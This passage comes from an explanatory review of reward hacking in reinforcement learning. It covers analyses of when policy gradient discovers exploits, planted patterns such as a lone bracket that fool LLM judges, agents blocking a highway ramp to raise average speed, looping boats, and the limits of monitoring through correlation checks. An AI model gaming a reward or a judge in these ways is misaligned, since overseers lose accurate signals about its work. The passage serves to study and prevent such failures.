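A language model does not start from random play. Its earlier training has already made some answers common and others extremely rare. Shang and colleagues worked out what this means for policy gradient in a simplified setting with a single prompt and a finite set of possible outputs. Each output *y* has a feature vector φ(*y*), a list of numbers that describes it, and the policy has a parameter vector θ. The product φ(*y*)·θ is the output's logit, and the policy gives each output the probability

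π(*y*) = exp(φ(*y*)·θ) / Σ exp(φ(*z*)·θ),

where the sum runs over all outputs *z*. This is a linear softmax policy. Shang and colleagues assume that training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward in very small steps, with no sampling noise. Time *t* in this model corresponds roughly to the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Their Proposition 1 gives the speed at which an output's logit changes:

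d/d*t* [φ(*y*)·θ] = π(*y*) *A*(*y*) ‖φ(*y*)‖² + Σ π(*z*) *A*(*z*) φ(*z*)·φ(*y*),

with the sum over all outputs other than *y*. *A*(*y*) is the advantage, which is the output's proxy reward minus the current average proxy reward. If the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the sum is zero and the logit changes at the rate π(*y*)*A*(*y*). An output's reward then matters only in proportion to how probable the output already is.

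An error can be harmless when the output it affects still earns less than the average reward. Suppose a bad answer should get a reward of −0.9 but gets −0.2, and the average is 0. The error is large, but the answer still has a negative advantage and generally loses probability. The average proxy reward never falls during this kind of training, so the answer stays below it. The error can still do harm if the answer closely resembles others that earn high rewards. It can also do harm if the answer is the best one under the true reward, because the error then stops the model from learning it.

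The same error can therefore harm a model whose answers earn little reward but not one whose answers already earn a lot, because it may raise a bad answer's reward above the weaker model's average but not above the stronger model's.

### Errors on improbable outputs

Errors can also be harmless because the faulty outputs are rare. Proposition 2 compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward from the same starting point. Let *Z* be the set of outputs where the two rewards differ, Δ the largest difference, and *B* the length of the longest feature vector. If the initial probability of *Z* satisfies

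π₀(*Z*) ≤ 2ε / [Δ exp(10*B*²*T*)],

then the two policies stay within ε of each other until time *T*. The distance here is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Shang and colleagues proved this for exact gradients, in which every output plays a part, so the result doesn't rely on the learner failing to sample the faulty outputs.

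The longer the guarantee has to last, the smaller the initial probability must be. With *B* = 1, Δ = 1 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it has to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the guarantee to last until *T* = 1, and below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for it to last until *T* = 2. (These figures are calculated from the formula; Shang and colleagues do not give them.) At the learning rate of 0.1 in their small experiments, *T* = 2 is only about twenty steps. Each further unit of time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000, while doubling the size of the error only halves that probability.

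The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and an exploit with a much higher initial probability may still take a long time to appear. A case with only two outputs shows how long; this calculation is not in the paper either. Suppose the outputs have orthonormal features, the exploit has probability *p*, and its proxy reward is higher than the other output's by *g*. The average reward is then (1 − *p*)*g* below the exploit's reward and *pg* above the other's. By Proposition 1, the exploit's logit rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*g* and the other logit falls at the same rate. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that logarithm grows at the rate 2*gp*(1 − *p*), which means that

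d*p*/d*t* = 2*g* *p*²(1 − *p*)².

While *p* is small, the factor (1 − *p*)² is close to 1, and the solution is approximately

1/*p*(*t*) = 1/*p*₀ − 2*gt*,

where *p*₀ is the initial probability. The right side reaches zero at *t* = 1/(2*gp*₀), which is the take-off time. With *g* = 1 and *p*₀ = 0.001, take-off comes at about *t* = 500. Halfway there, the exploit's probability has only doubled to 0.002. At *t* = 450 it is still only 0.01, and it reaches one half at about *t* = 506. Someone who checked the model at regular intervals would see almost nothing for most of the run.

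If *p*₀ is 9 × 10⁻⁷, take-off comes at about *t* = 550,000, but Proposition 2's guarantee lasts only until *t* = 1. The gap is this large because the proposition must hold for every set of feature vectors, including ones where training on other outputs raises the exploit's probability much faster than the exploit's own reward could.

In this two-output case, the sign of *g* determines whether the learner ever adopts the exploit, which agrees with the view that size and reachability decide. The product *gp*₀ determines how soon, so doubling either the exploit's reward advantage *g* or its initial probability *p*₀ halves the time. But rewards for different outputs seldom differ by more than a factor of a hundred or so, while their probabilities can differ by a factor of a billion, so the initial probability probably explains far more of the variation in timing.

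### Sampling and normalisation

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. If the exploit has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 sampled answers contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time. The other groups give the learner no direct information about it. The chance of discovery also depends heavily on how many prompts the exploit works on. At the same probability, a stock phrase that earns reward on any question has a 40% chance of appearing in a batch of 512 answers, while an exploit that works on only one question can be discovered only when that question is sampled.

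Once the learner samples an exploit, the size of the reward error may matter less than the two-output calculation implies. Many developers train language models with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of *G* is an exploit and the others all receive the same lower reward. The exploit's normalised advantage is then (*G* − 1)/√*G*, or 3.75 for a group of 16, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 100. If the other answers' rewards also differ, the size of the error still has some effect, but only until the exploit accounts for most of the spread in rewards.

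### Common outputs crowd out better ones

Policy gradient can favour a common output over one with a higher reward. In one of their experiments, Shang and colleagues gave the best of five outputs a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05. A mediocre output had a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 0.5, and the other three had rewards of −1. The average reward at the start is 0, so by Proposition 1 the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best output's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The best output loses probability at first because the mediocre output's logit rises so much faster.

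The policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When Shang and colleagues changed that output's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They call this a beneficial error because training on the wrong reward raised the true reward faster than training on the correct one. They also proved that the delay under the correct reward can be arbitrarily long. As the best output's initial probability *p* shrinks, the time needed grows at least as fast as *p*^(−14/13) under the correct reward and at most as fast as 1/*p* under the wrong one.

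The same mathematics applies if the output with the highest reward is an exploit and the mediocre one is what the designer wants. A common intended answer with a fairly high reward can then keep the policy away from a rare exploit with a higher one, at least for a long time. If a poor answer is common and the proxy overrates it, the policy may also stall there even though a correct answer would get more reward, much like the learner that kept walking into the pit worth 5 points.

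Shang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and the true reward was 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. One proxy reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. When the model was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, this proxy could lead it to learn only the easier one. The true reward could teach it both, but did so in only about half of the runs in the setting they report. When the model was initially about equally likely to follow either instruction, both rewards tended to work well. For some pairs, however, the model quickly learned both instructions from the proxy despite a large initial difference, so initial probability was not the only factor.

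### Judging a reward model together with its learner

People usually evaluate reward models by their ranking accuracy, the share of test examples where the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware version that ignores a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the average score of the language model's own answers. They also tried weighting each example by how likely the language model is to produce its answers.

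Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, normalising the rewards so that differences in scale would not matter. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Measuring accuracy on a general benchmark instead of the training prompts made the predictions considerably worse. They suggest that rankings contain too little information about the true reward and that benchmarks lack many of the relevant prompts and answers.

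Weighting by probability did not consistently help, but this is only weak evidence against the discovery view. For numerical stability, and to avoid a bias against long answers, Shang and colleagues used each answer's average probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word) instead of the probability of the whole answer. If one 100-token answer averages 0.5 per token and another averages 0.4, the first is about five billion times more probable but gets only 1.25 times the weight.

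Their detailed results contain better evidence for the importance of the initial policy. The small reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had a ranking accuracy of 82.8% in all four comparisons. For the language model OLMo-2-1B, it raised the true reward by 0.28, the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models. For Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while the other 12 reward models all raised it. It also lowered the true reward for Qwen3-1.7B. The reward errors were the same each time, so the difference must come from the language model and its interaction with training. Harm-aware accuracy didn't separate the harmful reward model from the harmless ones for Llama-3.2-1B, since five of the 12 harmless models scored the same or lower.

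### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the discovery view more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns of this kind. They then planted the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, rotating the rates so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.

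Their measure, exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. It is calculated by multiplying the number of answers per step by the model's initial rate of producing the pattern and by the judge's rate of accepting it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model initially produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5.

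Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest initial frequency in only two. Onset also came sooner in proportion to exposure, as the take-off formula predicts when the acceptance rate stands in for the reward gap. These results strongly support combining frequency with acceptance rate, although they come from one small model and a limited set of planted patterns. They also count against any version of the view based only on frequency. *SimHack* (2026) likewise reports that a higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily lead to earlier onset in its coding tasks.

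All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where an exposure of 1.92 was enough for a pattern to take over. On easy problems, patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 failed to do so. Proposition 1 may explain the difference. Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems but only 19% to 23% of answers to hard ones, so the reward for an accepted exploit was much further above the average on hard problems. In a further run, a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time made no progress toward taking over when the model's other answers were already succeeding 26% of the time.

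The exploit that the model was more likely to discover did not always last. In four additional runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns and made the more frequent one less likely to be accepted by the judge. The more frequent pattern took over first in all four runs. In three of them, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. In the fourth, the more frequent pattern stayed because the model had stopped producing the other one. So a learner can still switch to the better-rewarded exploit later if it keeps sampling it.

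Without planted patterns, the model didn't exploit the judge in 300 steps. It had produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which gives an exposure below 0.03 rewards per step even for a judge that accepts everything. The patterns that did take over had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Reaching those counts at a constant 0.03 rewards per step would take roughly 8,000 to 27,000 steps, so the result doesn't rule out exploitation in a much longer run.

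### How a rare exploit can become common

The sum in Proposition 1 describes how a rare exploit can gain probability indirectly. When the learner raises the logit of one output, it also raises the logits of outputs with similar features. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1. Its own reward raises its logit at a rate of 0.000001. A similar output with probability 0.2, an advantage of 0.5 and a feature product of 0.5 with the exploit raises it at a rate of 0.05, which is 50,000 times faster. If longer answers earn more reward, for example, a model could drift towards an exploit that appears only in very long answers, without ever having sampled it.

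How well a common intended answer protects against a rare exploit also depends on how similar the two are. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output delays the highest-reward one even more when their features point in opposing directions, and can prevent the policy from ever reaching it. When their features are similar, the mediocre output need not be an obstacle. A low initial probability is therefore least likely to prevent an exploit that resembles the intended behaviour.

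Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also change the chance of discovery. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf language models learned to exploit a faulty reward. Lyu and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on data with exploits in about 1% of the examples, the others learned to exploit it within 100 steps, even though their initial exploit rate was still close to zero.

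A test before training can easily miss rates this low. If a model produces no exploits in 4,000 sampled answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.075% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a training run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would contain about 58 exploits, even if the rate never rose.

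## The view that the learner's capability decides

On this view, a reward error that is harmless with a weak learner can do serious harm with a strong one. Pan and colleagues tested this by keeping each faulty reward fixed while making the learner more capable. Their learners were fairly small neural networks trained on three control problems and a video game, so they were very different from today's language models.

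### Four tasks and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic task, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules in a simulated city, and it sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. In the glucose task, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

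Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks and sorted the errors into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but weights them wrongly. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways.

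The table shows what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
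| COVID | Health cost weighted too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in one of four misweighting cases, three of four ontological cases and the only scope case. This is weak evidence that misweighting is safer, because if the five harmful cases were scattered at random among the nine, there would be a one-in-six chance that at most one involved misweighting. The types are also hard to tell apart. Leaving out the political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so it could count as an extreme case of misweighting, which would change the tally to two of five for misweighting and two of three for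 ontological errors. The task seems to matter at least as much as the type of error, since the true reward fell with three of the four traffic proxies and with neither of the Riverraid ones.

### What happened as the learners improved

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by network size, the only measure they applied to all nine proxies. In the five harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped abruptly past a certain size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which they called a phase transition. In the fifth, the glucose task, the decline was gradual.

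They used three other measures of capability as checks, each in one task. In Riverraid they trained the agent for longer. In the traffic task they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size and then reduced the step size, which left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task they reduced the noise in the agent's observations by having the simulated city test more people at random, and the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell slightly.

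The table lists the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement as harmless, because larger networks did not do worse on the true reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Whether this error is harmful therefore depends on which kind of capability increases. The figure of five in nine comes only from varying network size, over the range of sizes and the amount of training they used, so it could easily underestimate how many of the proxies a learner can exploit.

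### How stopped cars raise the average speed

In the best-known case, the highway merge, the agent controls cars waiting on an on-ramp to join a highway full of simulated human drivers, who slow down when another car gets too close. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all the cars.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so the passengers in those cars never arrived. With nobody merging, the highway cars kept up their speed, and the average speed rose because they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp.

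A short calculation shows when blocking the ramp pays. Suppose there are *H* cars on the highway and *M* on the ramp, the highway moves at speed *v* when nobody merges, and merging brings every car to the lower speed *u*. Blocking gives the higher average speed when *Hv*/(*H* + *M*) > *u*, which is the same as

1 − *u*/*v* > *M*/(*H* + *M*).

Blocking gives a higher average speed than merging if merging slows the traffic by a larger fraction than the ramp's share of the cars. With 40 cars on the highway and 4 on the ramp, that share is about 9%. If merging slows the traffic from 20 metres per second to 18, the average speed is 18 with merging and 18.2 with blocking.

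The error is also distributed very unevenly across situations. When all cars travel at similar speeds, a higher average speed means shorter commutes, so the proxy ranks situations as the true reward does. The rankings diverge when a few cars are much slower than the rest, because a stopped car lowers the average speed by at most its own share, while its commute time grows without limit. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would have found nothing wrong with it.

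So the structure of the error did contain a good deal of information. Before any training, someone with the simulator could have compared the rewards for blocking and merging and seen that a good enough optimiser would block the ramp. But they could not have predicted from this comparison which network would do so, because it does not include network size.

The change may have been abrupt because halfway measures don't pay. If the ramp cars creep onto the highway at 9 metres per second and the highway slows to 17 as a result, the average is 16.3, which is worse than either merging properly or not merging at all. A learner that improves its policy in small steps would then have to get through a range of worse behaviour before blocking began to look attractive. (These speeds are made up for illustration; the real simulator may not have such a dip.)

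### The argument from thresholds

If exploitation begins at a threshold of capability, no one can predict from the error alone whether a given learner will exploit it. In the merge task, the error was the same for every network, but only some of them blocked the ramp. Trials with weaker learners may not help either, because below the threshold the true reward can hold steady or rise with the proxy. A designer who extrapolates from small networks would then expect larger ones to do well. Skalse and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ibarz and others in which the true reward also rose with the proxy during training and then collapsed.

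Pan and colleagues concluded that phase transitions make it hard to monitor the safety of such systems. They proposed research on detecting bad policies after training, and offered simple detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Comparing actions may not be enough when small differences add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from the glucose task in which a policy acts almost the same as the trusted one but tends to give slightly less insulin, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

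The argument shows that the error isn't sufficient to predict exploitation, but the error may still be informative, and the experiments of Pan and colleagues suggest that it is. They also increased network size on the four proxies where the true reward did not fall, so knowing only that a network was large would have been a poor guide to whether it would do harm. Something about the proxy or the task separated these four cases from the five where the true reward fell, and capability determined when the difference appeared.

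### Capability as access to policies

Pan and colleagues varied what they call optimisation power, defined as the effective search space of policies available to the agent. On that definition, a more capable learner can carry out more policies, or can find more of them in training, and an exploit may be among the additional ones. Capability is therefore not really a rival explanation to reachability and discovery.

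The cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues illustrates the first part of this. In one version, the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned. If we add a battery that lasts for only one room, the proxy is unhackable, because it merely fails to distinguish between the rooms. If the battery lasts for two rooms, the same error becomes exploitable, because the robot can now clean the attic and the bedroom, which the proxy wrongly ranks above cleaning only the kitchen.

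If the battery lasts for all three rooms, however, the robot scores highest on the proxy by cleaning the whole house, which is also what the designer wants most. Greater capability can therefore make an exploit possible and later make the intended behaviour score even higher on the proxy than the exploit does. This may be relevant to language models. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger models tend to show smaller reward-hacking gaps in long coding tasks, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found for network size.

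The four measures of capability also work in different ways. Finer actions and better observations mainly let the agent carry out policies that it couldn't before. For example, an agent that can only accelerate in steps of 1 metre per second squared can't brake gently, however long it trains. Longer training gives the learner more chances to find policies that the network could already represent. A larger network could have either effect.

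In the merge task, network size probably mattered more for its effect on the search than for its effect on what the networks could represent. If braking at every step is enough to keep the cars on the ramp, even a tiny network can represent the exploit, because it only has to give the same output for every observation. The smaller networks would then have learned to merge even though they could represent the exploit. Pan and colleagues did not test this. It could be tested by starting a small network on the blocking policy and checking whether training on the proxy keeps it there. If it did, the threshold would come from the search, and a better exploration method could lower it.

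### How sharp the thresholds are

A graph can drop sharply even when the underlying change is gradual. Researchers have debated this for language models, some of which seem to gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer three explanations for such jumps: a measure that distorts gradual change, too little test data to detect rare successes, and too few large models tested.

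Their main example of distortion is a task that a model passes only if it gets every part of the answer right. If it gets each of *L* parts right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*^*L*. When they gave partial credit instead, the apparent jumps in GPT-3 models' arithmetic became steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, occurred under two measures, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full or no credit on multiple-choice questions.

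The same formula applies to a long exploit. Suppose an exploit needs 20 correct steps in a row and pays nothing otherwise.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A gradual gain in the learner's reliability at each step produces a steep rise in exploitation. The rise is real, because the reward arrives only at the end and the damage grows just as steeply, but anyone who measures the individual steps can predict it.

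The objection about distorted measures applies less to Pan and colleagues than to much of the work on language models, because they plotted average true return, which is a sum of rewards weighted by visits and has no pass-fail threshold. If that average falls steeply between two network sizes, the agents behaved differently. The graph can't show how steep the change would look with more sizes in between, or whether another run at the same size would have given the same result.

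Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how much the number of runs matters. They trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. Performance also jumped for many individual seeds when each was followed from size to size.

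If exploits behave in this way, a few runs can easily produce a false threshold. Suppose the chance of exploitation at four increasing network sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance of seeing no exploitation up to some size and exploitation at every size above it. Repeating the experiment could also move the apparent threshold.

If the probability of exploitation rises gradually with network size, a designer can get a warning by training many small networks. If 5% of them exploit the error, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including at least one that does, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. This doesn't work if there is a true threshold, because no network below it would exploit the error.

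There is good evidence that some thresholds are real. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so an experimenter with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum. The two clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on two multiple-choice tests starts to improve only once a model's training loss falls below a certain point, even when the score is the probability of the right answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds work by Gu and others in which the loss itself changes sharply with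 model size. All of these results are about language skills and facts, so they bear on exploits only by analogy.

Later work on the tasks of Pan and colleagues has confirmed the exploitation but has not settled at what level of capability it begins. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on faulty rewards for traffic, COVID policy and glucose control. In traffic, the median true return was −57,380, with a standard deviation of 3,530, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitates ordinary driving. The falls in the other two tasks were also much larger than the spread between seeds, so chance variation between seeds can't explain them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports the blocked on-ramp again. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reuses the three tasks, but with only one network size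 for each, such as four layers of 512 units for traffic. Finding the threshold would require training networks of many sizes, with many seeds, on a single faulty reward.

In the glucose experiments, Pan and colleagues trained on the patient's health risk and treated cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, and the true reward fell in both cases. Neither quantity is a safe proxy for the other, which suggests that the problem is how the two are related, rather than a badly designed reward.

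### Why a good correlation gives little protection

Pan and colleagues found that a proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward even where the true reward falls as networks grow, so a designer who checks only the correlation could miss dangerous proxies. For each network in the four tasks, they took one policy from the first 1% of training and the policy with the highest proxy reward, ran each for 30 episodes, and computed the correlation between the proxy and true rewards of those episodes. The correlation was usually strongly positive. It was somewhat lower for the trained policies but still high, and it was negative only in the merge task with average speed as the proxy.

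A negative correlation may therefore be a useful warning, although a single case is weak evidence. A positive correlation is clearly not reassuring, partly because this measure compares episodes of the same policy. Episodes with lighter traffic or a milder outbreak will tend to score better on both rewards whatever the agent does. The two rewards can therefore be perfectly correlated for a policy that does worse than another policy in every episode.

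Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using a different correlation. They start from a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy yields a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. Pan and colleagues instead compared larger networks with smaller ones. Under their test, a large network that does worse than a small one would show reward hacking even if it did better than the base policy, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it would not.

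In all five settings examined, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards was positive under the base policy and broke down after training on the proxy. One of the five was the merge task, where high average speed goes with short commutes as long as people drive normally. The correlation depends on both the reward and the policy, so a designer who measures it before training learns only how the rewards correlate under the policy at that point.

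A proxy can correlate highly with the true reward, or have a low average error, and still be badly wrong in a rare state. Suppose the proxy is exact except in one state, which the base policy visits once in 10,000 steps. The true reward there is five standard deviations below average, and the proxy puts it five above. The correlation under the base policy is still about 0.995. If training leads to a policy that always stays in that state, the proxy return rises by about five standard deviations and the true return falls by five.

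Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad things can get. With *r* for the correlation, σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and returns scaled to an average per step, it says that

(gain in true return)/σ_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, taken over the states and actions that the new policy visits, minus one. In the example, χ² is 9,999 and the formula permits a loss of 5.01 standard deviations, almost exactly what happens. If χ² had been only 1, the square root would have been 0.1, and any gain in proxy return above 0.1 standard deviations would have guaranteed a gain in true return.

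So correlation helps to predict the outcome, but only together with how far training will take the policy from the behaviour on which the correlation was measured. That distance depends partly on the learner's capability. A well-correlated proxy is safe for a weak learner that stays near ordinary behaviour, but may not be for a strong one that can reach rare states and stay there.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether limiting the distance prevents the harm by leaving the faulty rewards in place and adding a penalty based on χ². In traffic, the true return was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 after training without the penalty, and −1,150 after training with it. In the glucose task, the penalty improved the true return from −72,600 for the base policy to −47,600, while penalties based only on differences in action failed to improve on the base policy. The agents could still have carried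 out the exploits, but the penalty for visiting the states where the errors raised their reward outweighed the gain. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case, which a designer can't identify without measuring the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the faulty reward's correlation with the true reward.

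## What gridworlds, games and simulated bodies have shown

The best-known cases of exploitation come from gridworlds, video games and physics simulators. Hardly any of the researchers measured all four properties of the error, but readers can often infer some of them from their descriptions.

### A lap and a loop with the same reward

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues designed small tasks in which the agent trains on one reward and the researchers score it on another that it never observes. In the boat race task, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise round a track. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the track as a ring of eight cells, with an arrow in every second cell. The agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow cell clockwise and loses 1 point for every step. It can also earn points by stepping off an arrow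 cell and back on, without going round the track.

A lap and the loop both give +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so each earns 50 points over an episode of 100 steps, and their returns stay equal under discounting. The loop therefore doesn't meet the condition that an exploit earn more than the intended behaviour. It isn't easier to discover either. From an arrow cell, a learner that moves at random has a 1 in 16 chance of earning its next reward in two steps by going forward, and the same chance by going back.

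At each of the four arrow cells, going forward and going back are equally good under the proxy, so 16 deterministic policies are optimal. Only one of them goes forward at all four cells and completes laps. The other 15 get stuck in a loop at one of the arrows. (These calculations follow from the layout and are not in either paper.) A small reward for finishing a lap would make completing laps the only optimal behaviour, so a designer who compared the two behaviours beforehand could have fixed this easily.

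Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps each. Both went back and forth instead of racing. The paper plots the scores for this task but doesn't report the numbers.

Both algorithms also exploited the error in a second task, where the agent should water tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent walks into a cell containing a bucket, all the plants look watered to it. This exploit gives strictly more reward than the intended behaviour, though perhaps not much more. For example, an agent that walked round a circuit of ten plants would keep about 87.5% of them watered on average, so using the bucket would increase its reward by about 14%. The true reward would change far more, because only about 5% of the plants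 would still be wet after 100 steps without water.

The bucket must be easy to find, because the grids are at most ten cells wide and Rainbow began training with entirely random moves. In both tasks, the learner could easily find the exploit and gave up no proxy reward by using it, so all three views predict the outcome.

### Loops in video games

The boat race task is a simplified version of a real case described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI's agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that the reward for the targets changed the optimal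 policy.

OpenAI doesn't say how many steps a circle took, how long the agent trained or how often a random player would hit all three targets. But each target gave a separate reward, so the agent didn't need to complete the whole manoeuvre to get any. It would also have been rewarded for its first hits on the way round the course. The exploit length, counted to the first reward, was therefore much shorter than the finished behaviour suggests. The agent's margin over human players was also modest, since it would only have matched their average score if each circle had taken 20% longer.

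Other loops earn less reward than the intended behaviour. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents on 61 Atari games for 200 million frames each, or about 39 days of continuous play. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. Similar loops occurred in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agents found these loops quickly and stayed in them for the rest of training, without reaching a good score.

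Toromanoff and colleagues call these policies suboptimal, which would make them exploration failures like the pit worth 5 points. But their training procedure clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agents were not maximising the game score. In Kangaroo, finishing a level may earn a large bonus, but the agent would receive no more for it than for any other reward. The loops may therefore be closer to optimal under the clipped reward than under the game score.

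In Bowling, clipping clearly changed the optimum. Ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent earns more clipped reward by knocking the pins down a few at a time, and it learned to avoid strikes and spares. The reward for the intended behaviour is therefore 299 points too low. As with the pit worth 20 points, better exploration would only make the agent avoid strikes more reliably.

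### Reward models that stop learning

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) fitted reward models to comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips from nine games. Normally the comparisons continued while the agent trained. In one experiment, they instead froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

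In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse than one trained alongside its reward model. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. In the other six games, freezing the reward model had no such effect.

Ibarz and colleagues had added exactly these three games to the set because they are hard to explore. If the three failures had fallen on games at random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 84. One possible explanation is that hard exploration hinders discovery of the intended behaviour as well as the exploit. When the learner rarely finds the intended reward, even a small mistaken reward can dominate what it learns. These reward models may also have contained more errors, because the clips covered less of the game. Ibarz and colleagues did not measure where the errors were, so their results can't distinguish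 the two explanations.

Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When the comparisons continued, annotators could notice an exploit once it became common in the agent's behaviour and mark it down, and the next update of the reward model removed the reward for it.

### An exploit that took 380 million episodes

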